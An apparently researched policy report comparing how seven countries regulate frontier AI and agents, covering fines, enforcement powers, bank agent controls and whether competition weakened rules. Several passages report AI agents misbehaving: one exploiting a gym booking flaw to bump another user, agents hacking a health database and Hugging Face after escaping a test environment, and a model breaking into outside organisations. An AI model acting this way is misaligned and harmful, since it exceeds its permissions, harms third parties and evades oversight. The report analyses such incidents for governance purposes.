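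In October 2026 IMDA added a guide to testing agents, and the AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five companies that test AI for others, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. Companies that follow the guide examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would probably have missed this.

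### How a bank can deploy an agent

Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses AI agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth comes from, which banks need to know to detect money laundering. The agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents that customers supply. IMDA's case study covers the bank's limits on the agents and its human reviews, and the rest of the framework indicates how the bank could test and monitor the system.

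**Limits on access.** Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. It starts only when a set workflow triggers it, and it can't decide whether to accept a customer. The framework also recommends giving agents only the data and tools they need, and it recommends technical blocks over written instructions. An agent with no connection to the payment system can't transfer money, even if a forged document contains instructions to do so.

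**Human approval.** Staff check the agents' assessment of the financial documents for accuracy, and designated reviewers approve the final memo.

Before launch, the bank should test whether the agents follow its policies, use the right tools and complete the whole task correctly. It could give them the files of past customers whose memos it knows are correct, then add a few forged documents.

The framework recommends launching agents gradually and recording what they do. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Reviewers who approve every memo within seconds have probably stopped reading the memos.

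If the bank later let an agent move customers' money, it would need stronger controls, because payments are hard to reverse. The framework suggests human approval for such actions, which a bank might require only above a certain amount. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, worked with industry to publish a paper that adds an automatic check. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the check compares each proposed action with the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records the action, before the agent can go ahead. This is useful when agents act too fast for people to follow.

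The bank could legally ignore the framework, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do.

### Election deepfakes, scams and finance

Singapore is much stricter about a few uses of AI. In October 2024, seven months before a general election, Parliament banned realistic fake images, videos and recordings of candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. The ban applies from the start of an election until the polls close, and covers fakes made with older editing software as well as AI. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-assisted scams. In November 2025, Parliament also passed an online safety law that covers the abusive use of deepfakes.

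The first two laws carry these maximum penalties:

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| A social media service ignores an order about an election deepfake | Fine of S$1 million |
| Anyone else ignores such an order | Fine of S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| A designated platform ignores a police directive to act against scams | Fine of S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each further day |

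Singapore's maximum fine for a platform over one deepfake is therefore more than 30 times the maximum fine for a company under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

The choice of targets follows from the test in MDDI's July reply. The ministry considers how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. If they don't, the government acts once "a suitable response can be designed". An election deepfake meets that condition easily, because officials can see the harm and a platform can remove the video. A frontier model that might help an attacker next year is much harder to deal with, because officials would need tests that reliably reveal the danger and a foreign developer willing to act on the results. The weakness of this approach is that suitable responses may take longest to design for the most serious dangers.

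Sector regulators add more detailed rules, many of them as guidelines. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. It expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI, and institutions to manage its risks from development to retirement, including the risks of AI from outside suppliers, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

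### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

The government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. That funding predates the institute, so it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on testing advanced models.

The institute evaluates AI models for safety risks, takes part in joint tests with other countries and contributed to IMDA's October guide on agents. According to *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee Li Ying, 2026), Teo wants Singapore to become better at evaluating advanced models. But the institute can't compel a developer to provide a model, and it has less leverage than Britain's AISI because no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Singapore.

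In May 2026 the opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos and how it assessed the risk to the financial system (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2026). Teo referred him to her replies of the previous day. No Singaporean law gave the government a right to access the model.

### Can guidance bind companies without a law?

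The Tech for Good Institute describes Singapore's system as based on a belief that demonstrable trust can partly substitute for a general AI statute. This is quite plausible in finance. Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a bank follows its guidelines when it assesses the bank's overall risk. A bank that ignored the AI guidelines could expect closer supervision from the body that licenses it.

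The government could also use procurement to make testing compulsory for its AI suppliers without a new law. It is a large customer, and it could require them to provide an AI Verify report or a test by an accredited company.

Close ties with companies help too. MAS worked with 24 industry partners to develop a toolkit for managing AI risk, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). Companies that help write guidance have less reason to resist it, but they also get a chance to soften it. Some of this guidance may later become law. MDDI told Parliament that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policies.

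These pressures work on companies that need a licence, a contract or good relations with the Singapore government. An online shop may need none of them, and a frontier developer needs them much less than a local bank does. Under the MAS guidelines, a bank is accountable for AI that an outside company develops or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank can therefore ask OpenAI for test results, but OpenAI can refuse. If a supplier discloses too little, IMDA suggests that companies find an alternative or keep the agent away from sensitive data. The bank may then have to choose between a weaker tool and a risk it can't measure.

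The Online Criminal Harms Act gives the government some power over foreign services. The government can have a website blocked or an app removed from Singapore's app stores if criminals are using it. But it can't use the Act to make a developer test a model, delay a release or report a laboratory accident. So the objection that Singapore can't control frontier developers is largely right, though its guidance may work well on banks.

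### A harder tone in 2026

On 6 May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI did not specify a trigger, but said it would monitor how companies used agents and adjust the framework. The July reply at least explained what the ministry considers before it regulates.

Teo went further on 17 September, as the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. She compared AI with civil aviation, in which thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, as Lee Li Ying reported. On 2 October she called the AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient because malicious users could turn to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Her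 criticism of relying on the companies is fair, but a legal duty on developers would leave the same gap.

Then an OpenAI agent hacked into a national health care database in Australia, and MPs asked whether Singapore's systems could withstand a similar attack. Teo said that no government agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. The government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reported that Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, said on 7 October that existing rules and guidelines applied to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

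The measures IMDA announced a week later were still voluntary. Besides the testing guide and the accreditation scheme, they included a taskforce on AI-assisted cyberattacks for the telecoms and media industries, due to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. On 4 November the government was still working with industry and other countries to develop safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

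If binding rules follow, they will most likely cover high-risk uses in banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure, where regulators already have power over the companies. A legal duty on developers of frontier models looks less likely. Teo has said that no country can tackle AI safety alone, and Singapore has done much of its work on advanced AI through international projects such as the Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for safety research.

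## The seven countries' frontier duties and enforcement powers compared

Of the seven countries, only South Korea and France have binding frontier duties in force, and France has them through the EU. The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Proposed" marks anything that is not yet law, and "none" means no AI law gives the government such a power over frontier developers.

| | Legal status | Trigger for frontier duties | Duties before and after release | Power to demand information | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine | Enforcement so far |
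|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force | 10²⁶ operations and two other conditions | Assess, reduce and report risks throughout | Ministry can investigate | Ministry can order suspension | 30 million won | Mostly deferred until at least 22 January 2027 |
| Japan | Law in force, no penalties | None. Proposed: highly capable AI, still undefined | None. Proposed: safety measures, reports of serious harm | Requests only. Proposed: compulsory reports, inspections | None. Proposed: orders to fix safeguards | None. Proposed: 100 million yen | Requests and guidance |
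| United Kingdom | No frontier law | None | None; voluntary testing by AISI | None. Proposed: inquiries into AI cyber incidents | None. Proposed: orders to customers in critical sectors | None. Proposed: £17 million or 4% of turnover under the cyber bill | No frontier law to enforce |
| France (EU) | Law in force | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model; report serious incidents | Commission can demand documents and access | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Information requests only |
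| Canada | No AI law | None | None. Proposed: safety plans for large chatbots | None. Proposed: for chatbots | None. Proposed: compliance orders for chatbots | None. Proposed: C$20 million or 5% of revenue for chatbots | Chatbot bill in committee |
| UAE | No known general AI law | None | None; voluntary company frameworks | None known | None known | None known | US controls on chips only |
| Singapore | No general AI law | None | None; voluntary testing and incident reports | None | Can block services that criminals use | None | Guidance only |

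The Korean and European duties have much in common with recent American state laws. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including the EU's code of practice, and found that all of them expect developers to assess risks and take measures against them. Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely is more contentious. The idea has lost support in the United States, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out.

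### One model released in all seven countries

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $40 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in all seven countries. Outside testers then find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems without expert help. Nobody has used it for this yet. The model's training compute is three times South Korea's threshold and 30 times the EU's.

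**France.** Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer should already have notified the Commission of the model. The company is American, but the duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market.

The testers' discovery may not require a further report straight away. Developers must report "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by the harm they cause, and no harm has occurred so far. The developer must still assess and reduce the risk. If it ignores warnings from its staff, they can use the AI Office's new whistleblower tool. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes both this tool and a channel for complaints.

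The Commission can inspect the model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it would normally ask for information first, but that a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists would also allow it to start an evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same access as the developer's employees. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they tested.

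To halt the service, the Commission would ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. If the developer of a dangerous model had followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on an ordinary request. Refusing that request, or refusing access, could cost the developer up to $1.2 billion.

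**South Korea.** The developer must submit its risk assessment to the science minister if the model also meets the two conditions unrelated to compute. The developer might argue that the model doesn't meet the condition on basic rights, since the danger here is to a power grid. If the company has no Korean office, it must appoint a domestic representative, because its revenue is about 60 times the threshold for that duty.

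The ministry can investigate the developer and order it to suspend the service. A developer that refuses either can be fined up to 30 million won. During the grace period, however, the ministry apparently plans to act only in very serious cases. A dangerous capability that nobody has used might not qualify, so officials would probably have to rely on persuasion until the period ends.

**The other five.** No AI law in these countries would oblige the developer to report the discovery, and refusing to cooperate would bring no fine under one:

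- Japan could ask for information and give advice. Under the proposed law it could inspect the developer and order better safeguards, because cyberattacks are one of the dangers the law would cover.
- In Britain, AISI could test the model if the developer agreed. Under the cyber bill, ministers could order electricity companies to remove the model, and perhaps investigate the developer if those companies depended on it.
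- Canada could ask the developer to cooperate with its safety institute. The chatbot bill would help only if the model was available as a public chatbot, and its rules concern what the chatbot tells or does to users.
- The UAE has no known power to inspect or halt the model. The US government could restrict its export, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.
- Singapore could block the service once criminals were using it, but could not make the developer hand over the model for testing.

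Nearly all these governments, even those with strong legal powers, would therefore struggle to act on a danger discovered before anyone is hurt. Britain might learn of the danger first, through AISI, but be able only to publish a warning.

### Comparing the fines

The EU's maximum fine for this developer would be:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

At about 1,470 won to the dollar, South Korea's maximum comes to:

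30 million won ÷ 1,470 ≈ $20,400

The European maximum is therefore nearly 59,000 times the Korean one:

$1.2 billion ÷ $20,400 ≈ 58,800

Exchange rates change this only slightly. The figure of $21,000 that FPF gave for the Korean fine in 2025 produces a ratio of about 57,000. The developer earns roughly $1,270 a second, which gives a better sense of what each fine would mean to it:

| | Maximum for this developer | Time needed to earn it |
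|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20,400 | 16 seconds |
| Japan (proposed) | $628,000 | 8 minutes |
| EU | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| United Kingdom (proposed) | $1.6 billion | 15 days |
| Canada (proposed, chatbots only) | $2 billion | 18 days |

The British figure is correct only if the cyber bill's general maximum would apply to AI developers, which is uncertain. A high fine doesn't make a law a strong safeguard against frontier risks. The Canadian government, for example, could impose its fine only for breaches of chatbot rules.

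South Korea's fixed amount also burdens small companies more than large ones. A start-up with annual revenue of $2 million could lose 1% of it to a single fine, a far larger share than the American developer would lose. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer and a much better deterrent.

The $1.2 billion is a ceiling, and the actual fine would probably be much lower. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The process could take years, so a fine is a poor way to deal with a model that is dangerous now.

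### When an order matters more than a fine

An order to suspend or withdraw a model can take effect much faster than a fine, and the lost business can cost the developer more. If South Korea provided 1% of the developer's revenue, or $400 million a year, a suspension there would cost the developer about $1.1 million a day, more than 50 times the maximum Korean fine. If the EU provided 20%, or $8 billion, withdrawing the model there for 55 days would cost as much as the largest possible European fine. These figures assume that all the revenue in each market depends on the model.

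Loss of access also removes the dangerous product from the market, whereas a rich company could pay a fine and keep selling the model.

But if a developer ignores a South Korean suspension order, the fine is again only 30 million won. The order would still matter if Korean banks, hospitals and ministries stopped using the service, as most probably would once the government had declared it unsafe. A developer with little Korean business might disobey anyway. The ministry could enforce its orders more effectively if it could fine the company for every day it disobeyed.

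Any such order also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. A hospital might lose a tool it uses every day, and a company might lose the model that finds flaws in its software. A government could sensibly start with a narrower restriction, such as blocking the dangerous function or limiting it to approved users. Even a ban cannot recover copies people have already downloaded.

### Uses, models and where the threshold falls

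Most of the binding rules in the seven countries concern how people use AI. South Korea regulates AI in hiring and lending, Singapore bans election deepfakes, and Dubai's financial centre has rules on automated processing of personal data. Britain and Japan apply existing laws to AI in fields such as medicine and crime. Only South Korea and the EU add duties that depend on the model itself.

Rules on uses protect people from familiar harms, such as an unfair rejection by a bank, and local regulators can enforce them against local companies. They do much less in the power grid example, because the model becomes dangerous before anyone puts it to a regulated use, and the person who eventually misuses it will ignore the rules.

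Where duties do depend on the model, the level of the threshold decides whether a country's own developers have to comply. Mistral's largest model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations:

- that is 2.1 times the EU's threshold, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk;
- it is 21% of South Korea's threshold, so the Korean duty would not apply.

A threshold of 10²⁶ would have let the EU exempt Mistral and still cover our imaginary American developer. South Korea's threshold leaves its own companies room below it. The threshold may also make sense for safety if the worst dangers appear only in much larger models, but we can't tell from the number alone whether safety or helping domestic companies mattered more.

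The EU has an advantage over South Korea because the Commission can designate smaller models. A low threshold matters less if officials can add dangerous models one at a time, but they first have to discover that a model is dangerous, which takes skilled testers.

### The split between testers and regulators

Britain has more testers than the European Commission but lacks the Commission's legal power. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

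Similarly, South Korea's science ministry can investigate and issue orders, while the AI Basic Act gives safety research to a separate institute. The safety institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore, and France's INESIA, can't compel a developer to hand over a model.

Keeping testing somewhat separate from enforcement makes companies more open with testers. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because a regulator that helped a developer fix its model might find it awkward to fine that developer later. But the separation works only if testers can pass their findings to someone with the power to act on them. France has such a link through the European Commission, but nobody in Britain has general power to halt a frontier model.

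The Commission can hire outside experts to make up for its small staff. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it may count against some of the best candidates, since experts often gain experience of frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

A shortage of testers also leaves regulators dependent on what developers tell them. In November, three civil society groups and their supporters warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. They are right that this should be a priority, because a developer that understated its training compute by 20% could otherwise be hard to catch.

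### Enforcement against frontier developers so far

As of 6 December 2026, no government was publicly known to have opened formal proceedings against a frontier developer, or fined one, under any of the seven regimes. The EU had come closest, with its AI Office sending the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties.

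The main test came in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to Gao Ya (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

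*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers in September to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

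*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission's legal case is uncertain. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but Article 55's safety duties cover risks from a model's development (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The case would be strongest if the models were already on sale in Europe when they escaped. If they were unreleased, the companies would have a good defence, and the EU's regime, the strictest of the seven, would have a serious gap.

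## Does the race explain the weak provisions?

Fear of losing ground in AI explains some, but not all, of the weak rules in these seven countries. It is the best explanation for France's attempt to keep frontier AI duties out of the EU's AI Act in 2023, and for South Korea's reluctance to enforce its own Act. It explains less in Britain, where pressure from Washington fits the timing better. The UAE and Singapore had no known bill on frontier AI to weaken.

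### What would count as evidence

The claim is that fear of losing the race led governments to drop, delay or soften safety rules they would otherwise have adopted or enforced. A weak law alone doesn't prove this, because the government may never have wanted a stronger one.

The race is a more likely explanation for a weak provision if the government was considering a stricter rule, retreated as it became more worried about competitors, and did so in a way that helped companies it hoped would compete. It is less likely if something else explains the timing, if the stricter rule would hardly have affected domestic companies, or if an equally ambitious country passed a stricter rule.

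Ministers' talk of an AI race is weaker evidence than it seems that the race explains the weak provisions. A minister who gives in to a lobby or a foreign government would rather cite national competitiveness than admit this. Governments that are tightening their rules, such as Japan's, also talk about the race.

| | What the government dropped, delayed or softened | Other explanations | Support for the claim |
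|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed frontier duties in 2023; backed a delay to high-risk rules in 2025 | Mistral's lobbying; late technical standards | Strong for 2023, moderate for 2025 |
| South Korea | Chose a high compute threshold and deferred fines in 2025 | Lobbying by industry; American trade pressure | Strong on enforcement |
| Japan | Moved from considering binding rules in 2024 to a law without penalties in 2025 | Habit of using soft law; change of policy in Washington | Moderate |
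| Canada | Did not revive AIDA after it died in January 2025 | Flaws in the bill; doubts about acting alone | Moderate |
| United Kingdom | Repeatedly postponed a frontier bill from 2025 | American pressure; dispute over copyright | Fairly weak |
| UAE and Singapore | No known frontier bill | | No real test |

Most of these retreats came in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Governments were worrying more about competition while the US government was turning against regulation, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. For example, in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, Dogan Kosterit (2025) links Japan's policy change to growing concern about falling behind, but also notes that it followed a similar change in other major countries. Japan may have been afraid of losing to those countries, or may simply have felt free to regulate less once they did.

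France's campaign in 2023 is easier to interpret because it came before Trump's return. But France lost that argument, so the race is a better explanation of what its government wanted than of the law that now applies there.

### South Korea's frontier duty

South Korea shows that strong AI ambitions do not always lead to weak rules. It wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, yet it is the only one of the seven to have passed a binding duty of its own on frontier AI.

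The race partly explains the weak provisions. South Korea's high threshold spares Korean developers, so the country could regulate the largest models without slowing its own companies down.

The other part comes from how the science ministry applied the Act after the Assembly passed it. The privacy lawyer Min points out in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry could have used the decree to add new areas to the list of high-impact AI, but added none. The ministry wrote in its own documents that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min takes as a sign that growth had replaced oversight as its priority.

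The race seems to have weakened enforcement much more than the text of the law. That is plausible because parliament wrote the duties, while the ministry responsible for promoting the industry decides how hard to enforce them. The ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves in September 2025 (Yoo, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, 2025) and again that December (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025), so Min goes too far in calling the result largely an "empty shell".

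### Pressure from Washington

American pressure is the strongest rival explanation in Britain. The bill that ministers postponed in early 2025 would have required companies to submit large language models to the safety institute for testing. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers were reluctant to deter investment, particularly by American technology companies. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, the claim that they also wanted to please the Trump administration came from anonymous Labour sources, so it isn't conclusive.

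Britain had few AI developers to protect, so ministers were apparently worried mainly about the reaction abroad. The race still mattered indirectly, because the Trump administration's policy is, according to CSIS, an effort to win it, above all against China.

In South Korea the pressure was more public. NFTC (2025), an American business group, complained about the AI Basic Act in an October 2025 submission for the US government's annual report on foreign trade barriers. It objected to the compute threshold, the duty to appoint a domestic representative and the ministry's broad powers to investigate. The threshold applies to high-performance AI, though the group wrongly linked it to high-impact AI.

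The same week, the United States signed technology agreements with South Korea and Japan. The Korean agreement included work to "reduce operational burdens for technology companies", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Both agreements shifted cooperation between the countries' AI safety institutes and their American counterpart towards measurement and standards. Neither is legally binding (McKenzie, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, 2025).

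Trump made a more serious threat in January 2026, within a week of the AI Basic Act taking effect. He said he would raise tariffs on South Korea to 25%, mainly because it had been slow to carry out a trade deal. Bloomberg Law's *US Trade Spat With South Korea Driven by Tech Laws, Gridlock* (2026) reports that Korean rules on digital services had added to the tension, and that Vance had warned the Korean prime minister against penalising American technology companies.

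But the United States seems to have objected mainly to policies that helped Korean companies compete, rather than to AI safety duties. In its report that March, the US Trade Representative criticised South Korea for allowing only Korean companies to bid on a tender for AI chips and cloud services. It also objected to rules on cloud security, encryption and map data. None of the complaints listed in Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* concerns the safety duties.

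American pressure probably made Korean officials more cautious. MLex's *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making* reported that it had become a significant issue for those drafting the detailed rules. But this pressure can't fully explain the weak provisions, because the ministry announced the grace period in September, before the October agreement, and kept the frontier duty despite the objections. The agreement can't explain Japan's weak law either, because the Diet had passed that law five months earlier.

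The EU is the clearest evidence that American pressure is not decisive. US Vice President JD Vance attacked its AI rules in Paris in February 2025, but 17 months later the Digital Omnibus left the duties on frontier AI almost intact.

Britain's experience also raises doubts about what a country gains by holding back on regulation. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

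The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October. The administration had therefore dropped the policy before IPPR described it in November. Britain had no frontier law when Washington made the request, so avoiding legislation had not protected AISI's access. A law might have made the talks harder, but the episode gives no direct evidence either way.

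### Dependence, lobbying and legal habits

Reliance on foreign models gives a government a reason to be careful, and Reynolds used it to reject a testing duty. That reason became stronger in 2026, when the White House began deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). But those restrictions came too late to explain the retreats of 2023 to 2025. Japan also depends heavily on American models, but it is drafting penalties.

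Domestic lobbying is harder to separate from the race because lobbyists also argue in terms of competitiveness, but it helps to look at who would have gained. The French proposal of 2023 would have helped Mistral more than the smaller French companies that built on OpenAI's models, which suggests that lobbying influenced the details.

In South Korea, industry influenced how the AI law would be enforced but did not get everything it asked for. Lawmakers took up its case, and one of them, Hwang Jeonga, wanted a three-year pause in investigations and fines for start-ups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. The ministry promised a pause of at least one year and did not limit it to start-ups.

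Legal tradition explains countries' initial approaches to AI law. Singapore and Britain already had regulators for banks, medicines and personal data, and Japan was used to governing technology through guidelines. But these traditions changed little between 2023 and 2026, so they can't explain why governments changed their minds. Japan's planned penalties show that a country can depart from its tradition fairly quickly.

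Having few frontier developers could make a country either less or more likely to regulate them. Ministers may see no point in regulating companies based elsewhere, or they may find it easy because few domestic companies will object. South Korea, Canada, Singapore and the UAE all had few or no developers above the European threshold in 2025, yet only South Korea adopted a frontier duty. The number of developers alone therefore explains little, although Mistral's presence in France may help explain why France fought hardest against the European duties.

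### Does regulation delay new models?

Governments have good reason to fear strict rules if those rules cause developers to withhold their models. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

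The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). The study's total is 68 cases, so it appears to include a model twice if the company held it back in both places.

| Main cause | Cases | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages | 9 | 13% |
| Neither group | 3 | 4% |

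Data protection law was the main regulatory reason companies held back models, especially those trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

The delays rarely affected the best model available. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build applications on the model from the start.

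Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. The researchers attribute this to tougher enforcement and to European regulators taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. If they are right, a government can reduce delays without abandoning the rule by giving clear guidance early.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. That is reassuring for supporters of frontier duties, but the study can't settle the question:

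- The duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight-year period.
- The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period had ended.
- No country in the study required an independent test before release, so the results say little about the duty Reynolds rejected.
- The study covers four large American companies, which can afford lawyers better than a start-up can.

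The study's design has other limits. It uses the United States as the point of comparison, so it would miss a model that a company released late everywhere to meet European rules. The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public information, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. They warned that enforcing the AI Act could create new obstacles, according to Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026).

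Companies did not delay or withhold any public release from the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. GovAI cites the American export order in June and restricted releases such as Claude Mythos, and concludes that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. A middle power would not remove that barrier by weakening its own safety rules.

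### Does regulation move investment?

There is much less evidence on investment and start-ups. Ministers and companies often say that strict rules drive money away, but that mostly shows what they fear or want. Dogan Kosterit reports that some experts think Japan left penalties out of its 2025 law to avoid discouraging investors. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that penalties would have deterred them.

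National investment figures can't easily show how regulation affects AI investment, because a few huge deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure appears to account for 65% of European venture capital in AI in 2025, but only 28% when just the EU's 27 members are counted. Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. A country could therefore seem to benefit from light regulation, or suffer from strict regulation, because of where one company built its data centres.

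Even simpler relationships are uncertain. The same paper finds that more venture capital is associated with more AI hiring a year later, but only after adjusting for differences between countries and years. Isolating the effect of a new AI law would be harder, since energy prices, public subsidies and the supply of chips and skilled workers also change.

The seven countries offer only rough comparisons. France announced €109 billion in private investment six months after the AI Act entered into force, so the frontier duties did not keep all investors away. But these were pledges of future spending, and France might have attracted more without the Act. Japan has lagged under voluntary guidelines, which is a reason to doubt that light rules are enough to make a country competitive.

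| Claim | Grade of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Data protection law delayed some American models in Europe | Moderate |
| Enforced frontier duties will delay models | Too early to judge |
| AI regulation drives away investors or start-ups | Weak |
| Light regulation is enough to attract them | Weak, with Japan pointing the other way |

Governments that softened their rules to protect investment were therefore acting on a risk that nobody had measured well. Some caution was reasonable, particularly about rules that affect small companies, but the evidence did not justify treating every binding duty as a threat to growth.

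### Hacking as an argument for rules after April 2026

The Mythos release changed the debate because it made a safety problem look like a national security problem. Even the Trump administration briefly considered requiring checks on the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said developers might release them only after "they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order that followed in June was voluntary, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government body test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

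The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) linked the danger to dependence on foreign technology. It noted that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, had risen from 5% to 96% in about two years, even without counting Mythos. European companies and public agencies rely on American and Chinese models that they have little power to influence. On this view, a country behind in the race has more reason to want safety rules, because it is exposed to risks that others create.

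Japan is the clearest example of a government changing course. Its ministers began reviewing the AI Promotion Act within months of the Mythos announcement, and the planned duties cover cyberattacks first. The dispute with X over Grok had already exposed the law's weakness in January, but the proposed duties don't cover sexualised images, so concern about hacking better explains them. Japan still wants to compete and its policy still promotes AI, but it now treats security as a reason for a few binding rules.

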